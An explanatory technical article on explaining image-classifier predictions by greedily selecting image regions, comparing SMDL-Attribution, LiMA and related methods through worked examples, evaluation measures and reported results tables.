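# Greedy submodular search for the image regions that support a prediction, and what it costs

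## Explaining a prediction by selecting image regions

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class it has learned. When it labels a photograph of a bird as a particular species, these probabilities don't show whether the support for that label comes from the beak, the wing, or the branch the bird is sitting on. One way to explain the prediction is to divide the photograph into regions and find a few that keep the classifier about as confident as it was with the whole picture when everything else is hidden.

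Selecting image regions to explain a prediction is a form of attribution, which means tracing a model's output back to parts of its input. Most attribution methods produce a saliency map, which gives every pixel or region an importance value and is usually shown as a coloured overlay. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use such a map to examine a mistake by a standard classifier, which reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" marked the one black sheep, and Petsiuk et al. suspect that the training data contained too few black sheep.

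### Hiding parts of an image

A classifier needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so something has to stand in for the parts that are hidden. If S is the set of regions to keep, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write the masked image as

x_S = m(S) ⊙ x + (1 − m(S)) ⊙ x₀

Here x is the original image, m(S) is 1 on the pixels to keep and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and x₀ is a baseline image that replaces the other pixels. The baseline may be black, a flat grey, or a blurred copy of x.

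A classifier's confidence on a masked image depends partly on the filler. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas, which a classifier may confidently label a balloon. A blurred background reduces this problem because the revealed piece has softer edges. But blur is a poor way to remove a small patch, since a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore use blur when they reveal an image bit by bit and a constant value when they remove parts of one.

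Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they need. White-box methods use its internal quantities, mostly gradients, which are the rates at which the class score changes as the input or an inner layer changes. These methods are fast, but their results often depend on which layer one picks. Black-box methods use only the model's outputs on altered images. A search over regions can also be black-box, since it needs only the outputs for masked images.

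A few earlier methods serve as baselines for region search, and their output can also serve as its prior saliency map, an importance map computed before the search and used to form the regions. *Grad-CAM* (2016) weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the gradients of the class score, which gives a coarse map of the important areas. RISE multiplies the image by many random masks and scores each pixel by roughly the average confidence over the masks that kept it, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) introduced HSIC-Attribution in *Making Sense of Dependence*. It scores each region by a statistical measure of how strongly the model's output depends on that region. They report that it is as faithful as the best earlier black-box methods and runs up to eight times faster.

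### Scoring sets instead of single regions

Grad-CAM and RISE end with one number per pixel, and HSIC-Attribution gives each region an importance of its own. A list of separate numbers cannot record that two regions show the same thing. Suppose a bird has a yellow bar on each wing, and suppose the classifier's confidence in the species depends on what is visible as follows (the figures are invented):

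| Regions shown | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| left wing | 0.40 |
| right wing | 0.40 |
| beak | 0.30 |
| both wings | 0.50 |
| left wing and beak | 0.65 |
| right wing and beak | 0.65 |
| all three | 0.70 |

The two wings score highest individually, but keeping both gives a score of 0.50. Keeping one wing and the beak gives 0.65.

The table is a set function, meaning a rule that gives every subset of regions a number. Write F(S) for the number it gives to the set S. The marginal gain of a region e is the rise in the score when e joins the regions already selected:

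gain of e, given S = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S)

The right wing has a marginal gain of 0.40 when nothing else is visible. Once the left wing is visible, the right wing's gain is only 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, because the yellow bar is already in view.

A set function is submodular if a region's marginal gain never grows as the selected set grows. Formally, whenever S_a is contained in S_b and e lies outside both,

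F(S_a ∪ {e}) − F(S_a) ≥ F(S_b ∪ {e}) − F(S_b)

The table passes this test. For instance, the beak adds 0.30 to the score on its own, 0.25 when one wing is already selected and 0.20 when both are. The table is also monotone, meaning the score never falls when a region is added. A modular function is the special case in which each region's marginal gain is the same whatever else is selected. If the table were modular, the two wings together would score 0.80, and one could choose regions without a search by scoring each one once and taking the top few.

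A neural network's scores may not follow the pattern in this table. For example, a classifier might recognise a species only from the head and tail together, scoring 0.10 with either one and 0.60 with both. The second region then adds 0.50, when alone it would have added 0.10, so the function is not submodular. Revealing a patch of foliage might also lower the score by shifting the prediction towards another species, in which case the function is not monotone.

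### The selection problem and where it came from

Let V be the set of all n regions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, state the task as

maximise F(S) over all S ⊆ V with |S| ≤ k

or in words, find the set of at most k regions with the highest score. In the simplest case F(S) is just the classifier's confidence on the masked image x_S, though their own score has more parts.

Testing every subset of regions would take too long. Each subset requires at least one model evaluation, which is one forward pass of the explained model on one masked image. Three regions have 2³ = 8 subsets, so the table above has eight rows. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fifty regions for image classification, which gives 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At a thousand evaluations a second, a single photograph would take roughly 36,000 years. Limiting subsets to at most ten regions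 reduces the number to about 13.4 billion, which would still take about five months.

Chen and colleagues therefore search greedily. They start from the empty set, add the region with the largest marginal gain, and repeat. On the bird table this picks a wing and then the beak, which happens to be the best pair. If the search ranks every region, the number of evaluations grows with the square of n. If the function is monotone and submodular and gives the empty set a score of zero, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score. However, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which relies on the same kind of search, acknowledges that interactions among regions may keep a real attribution score from being exactly submodular.

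Chen and colleagues include monotonicity in their definition of "submodular". The more common usage treats the two properties as separate, so a submodular function can decrease when a region is added to the set. Their definition also uses a strict inequality, which would exclude modular functions, although their proof ends with the ordinary ≥.

In a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, Chen and colleagues recast image attribution as submodular subset selection and scored the result on the standard measures for saliency maps. They credit the idea of explaining a classifier by searching over subsets to Elenberg and colleagues, who in 2017 framed the interpretation of black-box classifiers as a combinatorial maximisation problem. In 2013, Jiang and Davis's *Submodular Salient Region Detection* had already selected image regions by maximising a submodular function,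 but to find the regions that stand out to people, not to explain a classifier.

The method goes by several names. Its code repository is called SMDL-Attribution, which is the least ambiguous label, but later papers call the method Greedy or LIMA. *Less is More* (2025), whose title opens with the same words as the original paper's, presents a different method called LiMA. LiMA also selects regions by marginal gain, but it does not require its score to be submodular or monotone.

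### Measuring how good a ranking is

If the greedy search continues until no regions are left, the order of selection ranks all n regions. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) makes such a ranking the goal, and defines the best one as the ranking that maximises the sum of F over its prefixes (the first region, the first two, and so on up to all n). A full ranking is convenient because its first k regions provide a set for every k. However, Gu and colleagues point out in their paper on initialization that the best set of k regions need not be the first k of a greedy ranking.

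Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two measures that most papers in this area report. They wanted a test that did not depend on human opinion about where the object is. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, an explanation that marks the road is correct about the classifier, but comparing it with a hand-drawn box around the car would count it as a mistake.

For the insertion measure, one starts from a blurred image and reveals the original in ranked order, most important part first, recording the confidence after each step. Insertion AUC is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. In the supplementary material for *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk and colleagues plot the confidence after i steps against i/n, for i from 0 to n. Take a photograph cut into four regions of equal size:

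| Regions revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If straight lines join the points, each step adds a strip of width 0.25 whose height is the average of the confidences at its two ends. The heights are 0.35, 0.725, 0.90 and 0.925, so the area is 0.25 × 2.90 = 0.725. If the same regions are revealed in the opposite order and the confidences run 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.45, 0.90, the curve starts and ends at the same values, but the area drops to about 0.32. Rankings that raise the confidence early therefore score higher.

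For regions of equal size, *PhaseWin* instead defines the area as the average of the confidences after steps 1 to n, leaving out the starting point. For the first curve that gives (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.825. The two results differ by the final confidence minus the starting confidence, divided by 2n. This is 0.10 for this curve, which has four regions, but at most 0.01 with fifty, so the choice of definition hardly matters for realistic divisions, except when comparing figures from different papers that differ only in the third decimal.

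Deletion AUC instead starts from the full image and removes regions in ranked order, most important first. Lower is better, because removing real evidence should make the confidence fall sharply. The two measures can favour different regions, as the invented bird shows. The best pair to reveal was a wing and the beak, which gave a confidence of 0.65. Removing that pair leaves the other wing visible and a confidence of 0.40, while removing both wings lowers the confidence to 0.30. When evidence is redundant, the smallest set of regions that supports a prediction can differ from the smallest set whose removal destroys it, but the same ranking is used for both curves.

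The last measure is average highest confidence, which is the peak confidence reached as regions are revealed, averaged over images. In the four-region example, confidence peaks at 0.95 with three regions showing, compared with 0.90 for the complete photograph. Chen and colleagues use the measure for images that the classifier gets wrong. They took 400 misclassified photographs from CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 bird species, and ranked the regions of each photograph by their support for the correct species. They then recorded the highest confidence in that species reached by the time 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the image had been revealed. A high peak means that some part of the photograph supports the right answer, and Chen and colleagues interpret the regions still hidden at the peak as the cause of the error.

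## Dividing the image, with and without a prior saliency map

A search over regions can only keep or hide a whole region, so the way the image is divided limits what the search can find. If a bird's beak and part of a branch belong to the same region, no order of selection will reveal one without the other. Smaller regions make this less likely but lengthen the search. SMDL-Attribution tries to avoid this trade-off by starting from a fine grid and using a prior saliency map to group the squares into fewer regions.

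### How SMDL-Attribution forms its regions

The original *Less is More* (2024) calls the squares of the grid patches. The division takes four steps:

1. Cut the image into N × N patches.
2. Run an existing attribution method for the class to be explained, and resize its map to N × N, so that each patch has one importance value.
3. Rank the patches from most to least important.
4. Give each region d = N²/n patches of adjacent rank. Region 1 gets ranks 1 to d, region 2 gets ranks d + 1 to 2d, and region l gets ranks (l − 1)d + 1 to ld.

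Each patch belongs to exactly one region. To show a region on its own, the method paints all the other patches black. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly blacks out a patch only if its rank is both below (d − 1)l and above dl, which is impossible, but the accompanying text makes the intended rule clear.

Take a 4 × 4 grid with the following ranks (invented), where 1 is the most important patch:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
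|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 15 |

With n = 4, each region has four patches. Region 1 has three touching patches near the centre and a fourth at the right edge that shares no side with them. Region 2 has two patches at the top left and two at the lower right, with region 1 in between. Region 4 includes three of the image's corners. A region in this method is therefore a set of patches with similar importance that can be scattered over the whole image.

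For the bird photographs in CUB-200-2011, Chen and colleagues use N = 10 and n = 25. The grid has 100 patches, so each region contains d = 100/25 = 4 patches and covers 4% of the image. They also test on two sets of face photographs, Celeb-A and VGG-Face2, where the model must recognise the person. For these images, which measure 112 × 112 pixels, they use N = 28 and n = 98. The grid then has 784 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so each region contains d = 784/98 = 8 patches and covers about 1% of the image.

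Grouping by importance does little harm in the background, where separating one piece of sky from another wouldn't improve the result. It's riskier near the top of the ranking. In the invented bird example, the best pair was one wing and the beak. A prior that ranks parts by their individual scores would put the two wings first, and if each region held two parts, the wings would form one region. The search could then no longer select just one wing and the beak. So the prior can reintroduce the redundancy that scoring whole sets was meant to avoid.

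The search still compares all n regions at its first step, regardless of how the prior ranks them, so region 1 has no advantage over region 25 and may be selected last. However, the search cannot split a region that the prior has put together.

### What the grouping saves

A full ordering of n regions scores n(n + 1)/2 subsets, since every search step scores each region that is left. Grouping the patches reduces this number as follows:

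| | Patches | Subsets scored if each patch is a region | Regions after grouping | Subsets scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 5,050 | 25 | 325 |
| Faces | 784 | 307,720 | 98 | 4,851 |

Putting d patches in each region cuts the work by a factor of roughly d², or about 16 for the birds and 63 for the faces. Chen and colleagues say they introduced the prior maps to speed up the search.

However, a plain 5 × 5 grid also has 25 regions, and ordering them also requires evaluating 325 subsets. The saving comes from having fewer regions, which doesn't require a prior. The prior only affects which pixels go into each of the 25 regions. Justifying it would require showing that its regions give better results than the same number of plain squares.

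### Comparing the prior with a plain grid

Chen and colleagues ran the search with regions from an HSIC-Attribution prior and with three plain grids in which every patch is its own region:

| Division | n | Celeb-A Insertion | Celeb-A Deletion | CUB Insertion | CUB Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 7 × 7 | 49 | 0.5642 | 0.1493 | 0.6903 | 0.1061 |
| Plain 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.5459 | 0.1365 | 0.6159 | 0.1024 |
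| Plain 14 × 14 | 196 | 0.5562 | 0.1284 | 0.5805 | 0.0853 |
| HSIC prior | 25 (birds), 98 (faces) | 0.5752 | 0.1054 | 0.7262 | 0.0613 |

The prior gives the best result in every column. On the birds its Insertion AUC is 0.7262, against 0.6903 for the best plain grid, and on Celeb-A it is 0.5752 against 0.5642. (The paper's own table lists 25 regions for both datasets, but the Celeb-A figures are identical to those it reports elsewhere for 98.)

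These figures do not isolate the effect of the prior, because the number of regions changed along with it. On the birds, the Insertion AUC of the plain grids falls as the grid gets finer, and the run with the prior used fewer regions than any of them. The paper's appendix varies N and n with the HSIC prior in place, which makes it possible to compare divisions with almost the same number of regions:

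| Dataset | Plain grid | HSIC prior | Insertion, plain → prior | Deletion, plain → prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-A | 49 regions | 49 regions (N = 14) | 0.5642 → 0.5757 | 0.1493 → 0.1133 |
| Celeb-A | 100 regions | 98 regions (N = 28) | 0.5459 → 0.5752 | 0.1365 → 0.1054 |
| CUB | 49 regions | 49 regions (N = 14) | 0.6903 → 0.6661 | 0.1061 → 0.0652 |
| CUB | 49 regions | 50 regions (N = 10) | 0.6903 → 0.6917 | 0.1061 → 0.0689 |
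| CUB | 100 regions | 98 regions (N = 14) | 0.6159 → 0.6343 | 0.1024 → 0.0769 |

The prior lowers Deletion AUC in all five rows, by 0.026 to 0.041. It raises Insertion AUC in both face rows, but for the birds Insertion AUC rises, falls or stays about level depending on the grid.

For the birds in the first table, most of the prior-based division's advantage on Insertion seems to come from using fewer regions, whereas its lower Deletion AUC seems to come from the prior. The division is 0.0359 ahead of the best plain grid on Insertion. Moving from 49 plain squares to 50 prior-based regions accounts for 0.0014 of that, and going from 50 to 25 prior-based regions accounts for the other 0.0345. A run with a plain 5 × 5 grid on the same photographs would settle whether the number of regions explains the Insertion gain, but Chen and colleagues report one only for birds that the classifier got wrong.

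The size of the patches also matters. In one run on Celeb-A, Chen and colleagues ranked individual pixels and grouped them into 98 regions of 128 pixels each. Insertion AUC was 0.5404 and Deletion AUC was 0.1258, both worse than the 0.5752 and 0.1054 for 98 regions built from 4 × 4 patches. The regions had the same area in both runs, so the likely cause is that scattered single pixels rarely show a recognisable feature.

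### Photographs that the classifier gets wrong

The prior looks weakest on the 400 misclassified birds. The plain 10 × 10 grid reached an average highest confidence of 0.5237, against 0.4513 with the HSIC prior, but its Insertion AUC was lower. Here are the two results from Chen and colleagues beside those for two other plain grids:

| Division | n | Highest confidence within the first 25% of the image | Highest confidence overall | Insertion AUC |
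|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC prior | 25 | 0.2430 | 0.4513 | 0.1772 |
| Plain 5 × 5 | 25 | 0.2597 | 0.4514 | 0.1708 |
| Plain 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.2020 | 0.5237 | 0.1519 |
| Plain 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.1667 | 0.5468 | 0.1247 |

A search with 100 small regions has many more combinations to choose from, so it can reach a higher peak confidence. But confidence rises more slowly at first and may not stay high, which lowers the area under the curve.

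With 25 regions each, the plain grid and the HSIC prior reach practically the same peak, so the higher peak of the 10 × 10 grid again reflects the number of regions. Chen and colleagues tried two variants of Grad-CAM as priors on these photographs. Grad-CAM++ reached a peak of 0.4193 and an Insertion AUC of 0.1672, and Score-CAM reached 0.4082 and 0.1622. The plain 5 × 5 grid did better than both variants on both measures.

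One possible reason is that the prior is poor on these images. Without a region search, the HSIC map for the correct species reached an average peak of only 0.2493, so its ranking of the patches may not be a good guide to which ones to group.

### How much the choice of prior matters

For correctly classified images, Chen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with six priors. Besides Grad-CAM, RISE and HSIC-Attribution they used Saliency, which takes the gradient of the class score at each pixel, and two methods that fit a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered images, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The table gives the Insertion AUC of each map on its own and after the search had reordered regions built from it:

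| Prior | Celeb-A, map alone | Celeb-A, with search | CUB, map alone | CUB, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.4632 | 0.5465 | 0.6585 | 0.6927 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.3721 | 0.4927 | 0.7224 | 0.7231 |
| LIME | 0.5246 | 0.5496 | 0.6812 | 0.6994 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.5246 | 0.5504 | 0.6763 | 0.6920 |
| RISE | 0.5703 | 0.5719 | 0.7193 | 0.7245 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.5692 | 0.5752 | 0.6843 | 0.7262 |

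The search improved on the map in every case, and the same holds for Deletion AUC and for VGG-Face2. Some gains were tiny, at only 0.0007 for Grad-CAM on the birds and 0.0016 for RISE on Celeb-A. The paper gives no error bars, so it's hard to say whether differences this small are meaningful.

Poor maps gain the most from the search, so the gap between priors narrows but does not close. On Celeb-A, the best and worst maps differ by 0.198 without the search and by 0.083 after it. Regions built from Grad-CAM score 0.4927 after the search, still below the 0.5692 that the HSIC map scores without it. One would expect this if the search can reorder regions but cannot change their contents.

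Chen and colleagues conclude that more advanced attribution methods make better priors. The face results fit this reasonably well, but the bird results are less clear. For the birds, Grad-CAM has the best map before the search but ranks third after it, while HSIC-Attribution rises from third to first. A map can rank patches well overall and still group patches that would be better kept separate for the search.

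### The cost of computing the prior

The count of 325 subsets for the birds does not include the computation needed to produce the map. Saliency and Grad-CAM each need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so they add almost no computation. But a search that depends on them is no longer black-box.

RISE and HSIC-Attribution use only the model's outputs, but they need many evaluations. In the PhaseWin experiments of June 2026, Gu and colleagues used 1,536 model evaluations per image for HSIC-Attribution and 5,000 for RISE. At one evaluation per subset, the search on 25 regions takes 325 evaluations, so computing the HSIC prior would take almost five times as many as the search it is meant to speed up. The actual score needs more than one evaluation per subset, but even at three the search would take 975.

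For the birds, the total with an HSIC prior would be 1,536 + 325 = 1,861 evaluations, enough to fully order 60 plain regions. With RISE the total is 5,325, slightly more than the 5,050 needed to order all 100 patches individually, but if each subset takes two or more evaluations, using the prior requires fewer in total. For the faces, the prior accounts for a smaller share of the total because the search alone scores 4,851 subsets, and ordering the 784 patches individually would be impractical.

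These totals use budgets from a different experiment because Chen and colleagues do not state how many evaluations they used to compute their priors. They ran the baseline methods with Xplique, an open-source attribution library, and report processing time only as a function of how many regions the search selects. The 2026 budgets therefore show only roughly how many evaluations the priors required. Gu and colleagues also ran a greedy search without a prior on 50 regions, which averaged about 1,736 evaluations per image on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large image-and-text model. Computing an HSIC map takes nearly as many evaluations as that entire search.

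### Superpixels and object masks

The main alternative is to divide the image into superpixels, which are connected groups of pixels with similar colours. Their borders tend to follow visible edges, so a superpixel is more likely than a square to contain only beak or only branch. Computing them does not require running the model being explained.

The best-known method, SLIC, clusters pixels by colour and position together. It places cluster centres on a regular grid with spacing s and assigns each pixel to the nearby centre with the smallest distance

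D = √(d_c² + (d_s/s)² m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much position counts relative to colour. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats. A large m gives compact, almost square pieces, and a small m gives irregular ones that follow edges more closely. SLICO is a variant that adjusts m separately for each superpixel, so the user only has to choose roughly how many there should be. SEEDS starts from rectangular blocks and moves their borders, keeping a change if it makes the colours within each block more uniform.

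Segment Anything (SAM), a segmentation model released by Meta in 2023, proposes masks for objects and parts of objects without needing a list of classes. The masks can overlap and leave gaps, so they don't yet divide the image into separate regions that cover it. The LiMA paper, *Less is More* (2025), turns them into such a division by removing any overlap from the larger of the two masks, dropping masks that are too small, and putting the pixels that no mask covers into a final region.

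The slides for the 2024 ICLR presentation of *Less is More* already list, as an extension, ways to divide the image without the prior saliency map. The Insertion AUC is 0.7236 with the prior saliency map, 0.7604 with SLICO, 0.8862 with SEEDS and 0.6803 with SAM. The slide does not give the number of images behind these figures, which may come from a single example, so the large lead of SEEDS is weak evidence.

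LiMA then dropped the prior. The paper explains that the earlier method's performance depended on the quality of the prior, and that the new regions should correspond better to meaningful parts of the image. It recommends dividing the image with SLICO, SAM or plain patches, and uses 49 SLICO regions by default. Patches remain useful where there are no objects to outline. For sound classifiers, the paper divides the spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time, into a plain 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 grid.

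Their comparison with SMDL-Attribution covers several models, including three that link images with text (CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind). Each cell gives Insertion AUC first and Deletion AUC second:

| Images and model | SMDL-Attribution (prior) | LiMA with SLICO | LiMA with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-A, ResNet-101 | 0.5752 / 0.1054 | 0.5849 / 0.0668 | not reported |
| CUB, ResNet-101 | 0.7262 / 0.0613 | 0.7748 / 0.0560 | 0.7106 / 0.0829 |
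| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L | 0.6752 / 0.1351 | 0.7441 / 0.0926 | 0.7151 / 0.1905 |
| ImageNet, ImageBind | 0.6652 / 0.1378 | 0.7463 / 0.1280 | 0.7341 / 0.2210 |
| ImageNet, LanguageBind | 0.5082 / 0.0885 | 0.6058 / 0.0642 | 0.6690 / 0.2228 |

LiMA with SLICO beats the older method on both measures in every row. The paper attributes the improvement on the three image-and-text models to the new division, but its experiment can't show that because LiMA also changed the weights in the score, replaced one of the score's components and used a different search. The number of regions changed too, from 25 to 49 for the birds and from 98 to 49 for the faces. Neither paper reports a run that changes only the division, from the prior saliency map to superpixels.

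SLICO and SAM can be compared more directly, since both use the LiMA score and search. SAM's Deletion AUC is much worse than SLICO's wherever both were tested, and its Insertion AUC is lower except on LanguageBind. The LiMA paper attributes this to SAM sometimes returning very large regions that mix evidence for and against the class. SAM does better on misclassified images, where a coherent object part can greatly raise confidence in the correct class. On the misclassified birds, with the same ResNet-101 classifier, it reached an average highest confidence of 0.7916, compared with 0.6003 for SLICO and 0.4513 for SMDL-Attribution. But users can't control how many regions SAM produces, so they can't set the length of the search in advance.

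With superpixels, the number of regions is a setting. This makes search methods easier to compare, because each can work on the same regions and the results don't depend on a separate attribution method. Gu and colleagues use SLIC or SLICO by default, and raise the number of regions from 50 to 64 when they explain image captions. But superpixels follow colour, so they can split an evenly lit wing in two or merge a brown bird with a brown branch, and they stay the same whichever class one wants to explain. Region search methods have since started using attribution maps again, now to choose which regions to select first, so a mistake in the map no longer determines how the image is divided.

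## Scoring a set of regions

Once the image is divided, the search needs a score for every set of regions it considers. SMDL-Attribution calculates this score by adding four terms. Later methods have moved back towards the plain class probability, but they measure the model's response twice, once with only the selected regions shown and once with those regions removed.

### The four terms of SMDL-Attribution

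The original *Less is More* works mainly with the classifier's features, which are the numbers that the network's final layer turns into class scores. Here φ(S) denotes the features when only the regions in S are visible, and t is a target vector of the same length. For the birds, t is the vector of the final layer's weights for the species in question. For the faces, where the task is to tell whether two photographs show the same person, t is the feature vector of the complete photograph. Reading the features takes slightly more access than reading the outputs, so this score is not strictly black-box.

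Two of the terms compare features with the target:

consistency(S) = cos(φ(S), t)

collaboration(S) = 1 − cos(φ(V∖S), t)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. V∖S is the set of regions outside S. Consistency is high when the selected regions, shown alone, produce features close to the target. Collaboration is high when the image without those regions no longer produces features close to the target.

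The paper introduces the collaboration score for regions that have little effect by themselves but are necessary for the prediction. According to the paper, it should help most at the start of the search. This seems plausible because with only one bird region visible, 96% of the image is black and the features may mean very little, whereas removing that region from the full photograph leaves a nearly normal picture.

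The effectiveness term discourages the search from selecting regions that look alike to the network:

effectiveness(S) = sum over each region i in S of the smallest d(φ(i), φ(j)), where j is any other region in S

The distance d is one minus the cosine, and φ(i) is the feature vector of region i shown alone. Suppose the features of a bird's two wings are 0.1 apart and the beak is 0.6 from each wing (invented figures). One wing and the beak are each 0.6 from their nearest neighbour, so together they score 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Adding the other wing lowers the score to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8, because the two wings are near-duplicates. A single region has no neighbour and therefore no score, so the formula can't be used to choose the first region.

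Confidence comes from a second network. Evidential deep learning trains a classifier to produce a positive amount of evidence e_c for each of K classes, and treats a low total as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The term is

confidence(S) = 1 − K / (sum over all classes of (e_c + 1))

With 200 bird species and a total evidence of 200, the uncertainty is 200/400, so confidence is 0.5. If the total evidence rises to 1,800, confidence rises to 0.9. This score is meant to keep the search away from masked images unlike anything in the training data. But the formula adds up the evidence for all classes, so evidence for the wrong species raises the score as much as evidence for the right one. The score also comes from a separately trained ResNet-101, whose confidence may differ from that of the classifier being explained.

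Effectiveness doesn't depend on the target class either. A patch of sky, a branch and a wing would score well because they differ a lot from one another. The paper therefore adds a consistency score to tie the selected regions to the class.

The full score is a weighted sum of the four terms, with every weight set to 1 by default. The terms are on different scales. Confidence lies between 0 and 1 and the two cosine terms can change by at most 2, but effectiveness sums one distance per selected region and can keep growing as the set grows.

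### Which terms do the work

The paper repeated the search with different combinations of terms, using regions built from the HSIC prior:

| Terms used | Celeb-A Insertion | Celeb-A Deletion | CUB Insertion | CUB Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.5752 | 0.1054 | 0.7262 | 0.0613 |
| Confidence only | 0.1795 | 0.3161 | 0.3455 | 0.3850 |
| Effectiveness only | 0.5615 | 0.1211 | 0.6383 | 0.0835 |
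| Consistency only | 0.2291 | 0.2849 | 0.6905 | 0.1019 |
| Collaboration only | 0.3053 | 0.1591 | 0.5409 | 0.0771 |
| Consistency and collaboration | 0.3617 | 0.1558 | 0.7181 | 0.0641 |
| All but confidence | 0.5735 | 0.1074 | 0.7169 | 0.0632 |
| All but effectiveness | 0.2616 | 0.1993 | 0.7227 | 0.0623 |
| All but consistency | 0.5712 | 0.1067 | 0.6753 | 0.0651 |
| All but collaboration | 0.5750 | 0.1088 | 0.7090 | 0.0811 |

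On the faces, Insertion AUC depends mainly on whether the combination includes effectiveness. Every combination with it reaches at least 0.5615, and none without it exceeds 0.3617. This is strange, because effectiveness doesn't take into account whose face the model is meant to recognise.

Scale may be part of the reason, because each face region is so small that adding one barely moves the cosine terms, while effectiveness can change by a whole distance. This would explain why the other terms hardly matter once effectiveness is present, but not why ordering regions by variety works so well. Perhaps regions containing part of an eye or mouth have unusual features, while patches of skin and background resemble each other, so a search for variety picks up the distinctive parts early. The paper doesn't test either idea. The HSIC map already did almost as well on these faces without any search,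 so the score had little room to show an advantage.

The bird results are easier to understand. The paper concludes that collaboration matters more for the birds, and dropping it causes the largest rise in Deletion AUC, from 0.0613 to 0.0811. But dropping consistency causes the largest fall in Insertion AUC, from 0.7262 to 0.6753. One would expect this pattern from the formulas, since consistency measures what the selected regions do alone and collaboration measures what happens without them. Effectiveness adds only 0.0035 to Insertion AUC.

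Confidence does badly alone on both datasets. Combining it with other scores helps slightly on the birds, but on the faces, adding it to consistency and collaboration lowers Insertion AUC from 0.3617 to 0.2616.

Of the two target terms, consistency matters more for misclassified birds. With the HSIC prior, dropping consistency lowers the average highest confidence from 0.4513 to 0.2600, while dropping collaboration lowers it only to 0.4220. When the classifier gets a photograph wrong, it often gives the correct species little support to begin with, so removing a region can't reduce that support by much.

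The paper also varied the weights on the birds, raising one at a time and leaving the others at 1:

| Term with the higher weight | Insertion at 20 | Deletion at 20 | Insertion at 100 | Deletion at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.5979 | 0.1333 | 0.4059 | 0.3198 |
| Effectiveness | 0.6725 | 0.0753 | 0.6537 | 0.0793 |
| Consistency | 0.7276 | 0.0645 | 0.7221 | 0.0689 |
| Collaboration | 0.7174 | 0.0597 | 0.7010 | 0.0657 |

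The paper concludes from this that the weights need little tuning and should be left at 1. That is reasonable advice for consistency and collaboration, since Insertion AUC stays at 0.70 or above even when one of them is weighted a hundred times as heavily as the rest. It is wrong for confidence, where a weight of 20 cuts Insertion AUC from 0.7262 to 0.5979 and more than doubles Deletion AUC. On the bird images, then, the two terms that refer to the target contribute most of the benefit, and the other two help only at low weights.

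### The two-sided score

Let G(S) be the model's response when only S is visible, meaning any single number for how strongly the model supports the output to be explained. In their PhaseWin paper, Gu and colleagues write the score behind the later methods as

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V∖S)

The first term is the response to the selected regions alone. The other two give the drop in response when those regions are removed from the full image.

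Consistency plus collaboration already has this form. If G(S) is cos(φ(S), t), their sum is G(S) + 1 − G(V∖S). This differs from F(S) by 1 − G(V), which is the same for every set of regions in a given image, so the search selects the same regions with either score.

Taking the invented bird's scores as G, with G(V) = 0.70, gives:

| S | G(S) | G(V∖S) | F(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left wing | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
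| Beak | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both wings | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Left wing and beak | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

A greedy search on G starts with a wing, whereas one on F starts with the beak, because the bird has two wings but only one beak. Both searches select one wing and the beak as the best pair.

The same table also shows a drawback of the two-sided score F. With G, the second wing had a marginal gain of only 0.10 once the first was visible. With F, its gain is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, the same as if it were selected first. Showing one wing reduces how much the other adds to the response, but removing one wing increases how much the response falls when the other is removed, and here the two effects cancel. They cancel exactly whenever regions affect the response only individually and in pairs. If three or more regions interact, as they may well do in a real network, a region's gain can still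 depend partly on which others are selected. The two-sided score can therefore lose some of the sensitivity to redundancy that was the reason for scoring sets.

Gu and colleagues see the interaction effect as an advantage. Their intuition is that the term for the remaining regions compensates for higher-order interactions and makes the score better suited to ranking. They also note that methods using the two-sided form have performed better than those using G alone.

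Some of that success follows from how the field measures it. If G is the class probability, the regions have equal size, and the search and the test hide regions in the same way, then the average of F over the prefixes of a ranking is

Insertion AUC − Deletion AUC + G(V)

G(V) doesn't depend on the ranking, so a method that searches for high values of F is directly searching for good results on the two standard measures. Grad-CAM and RISE don't do this.

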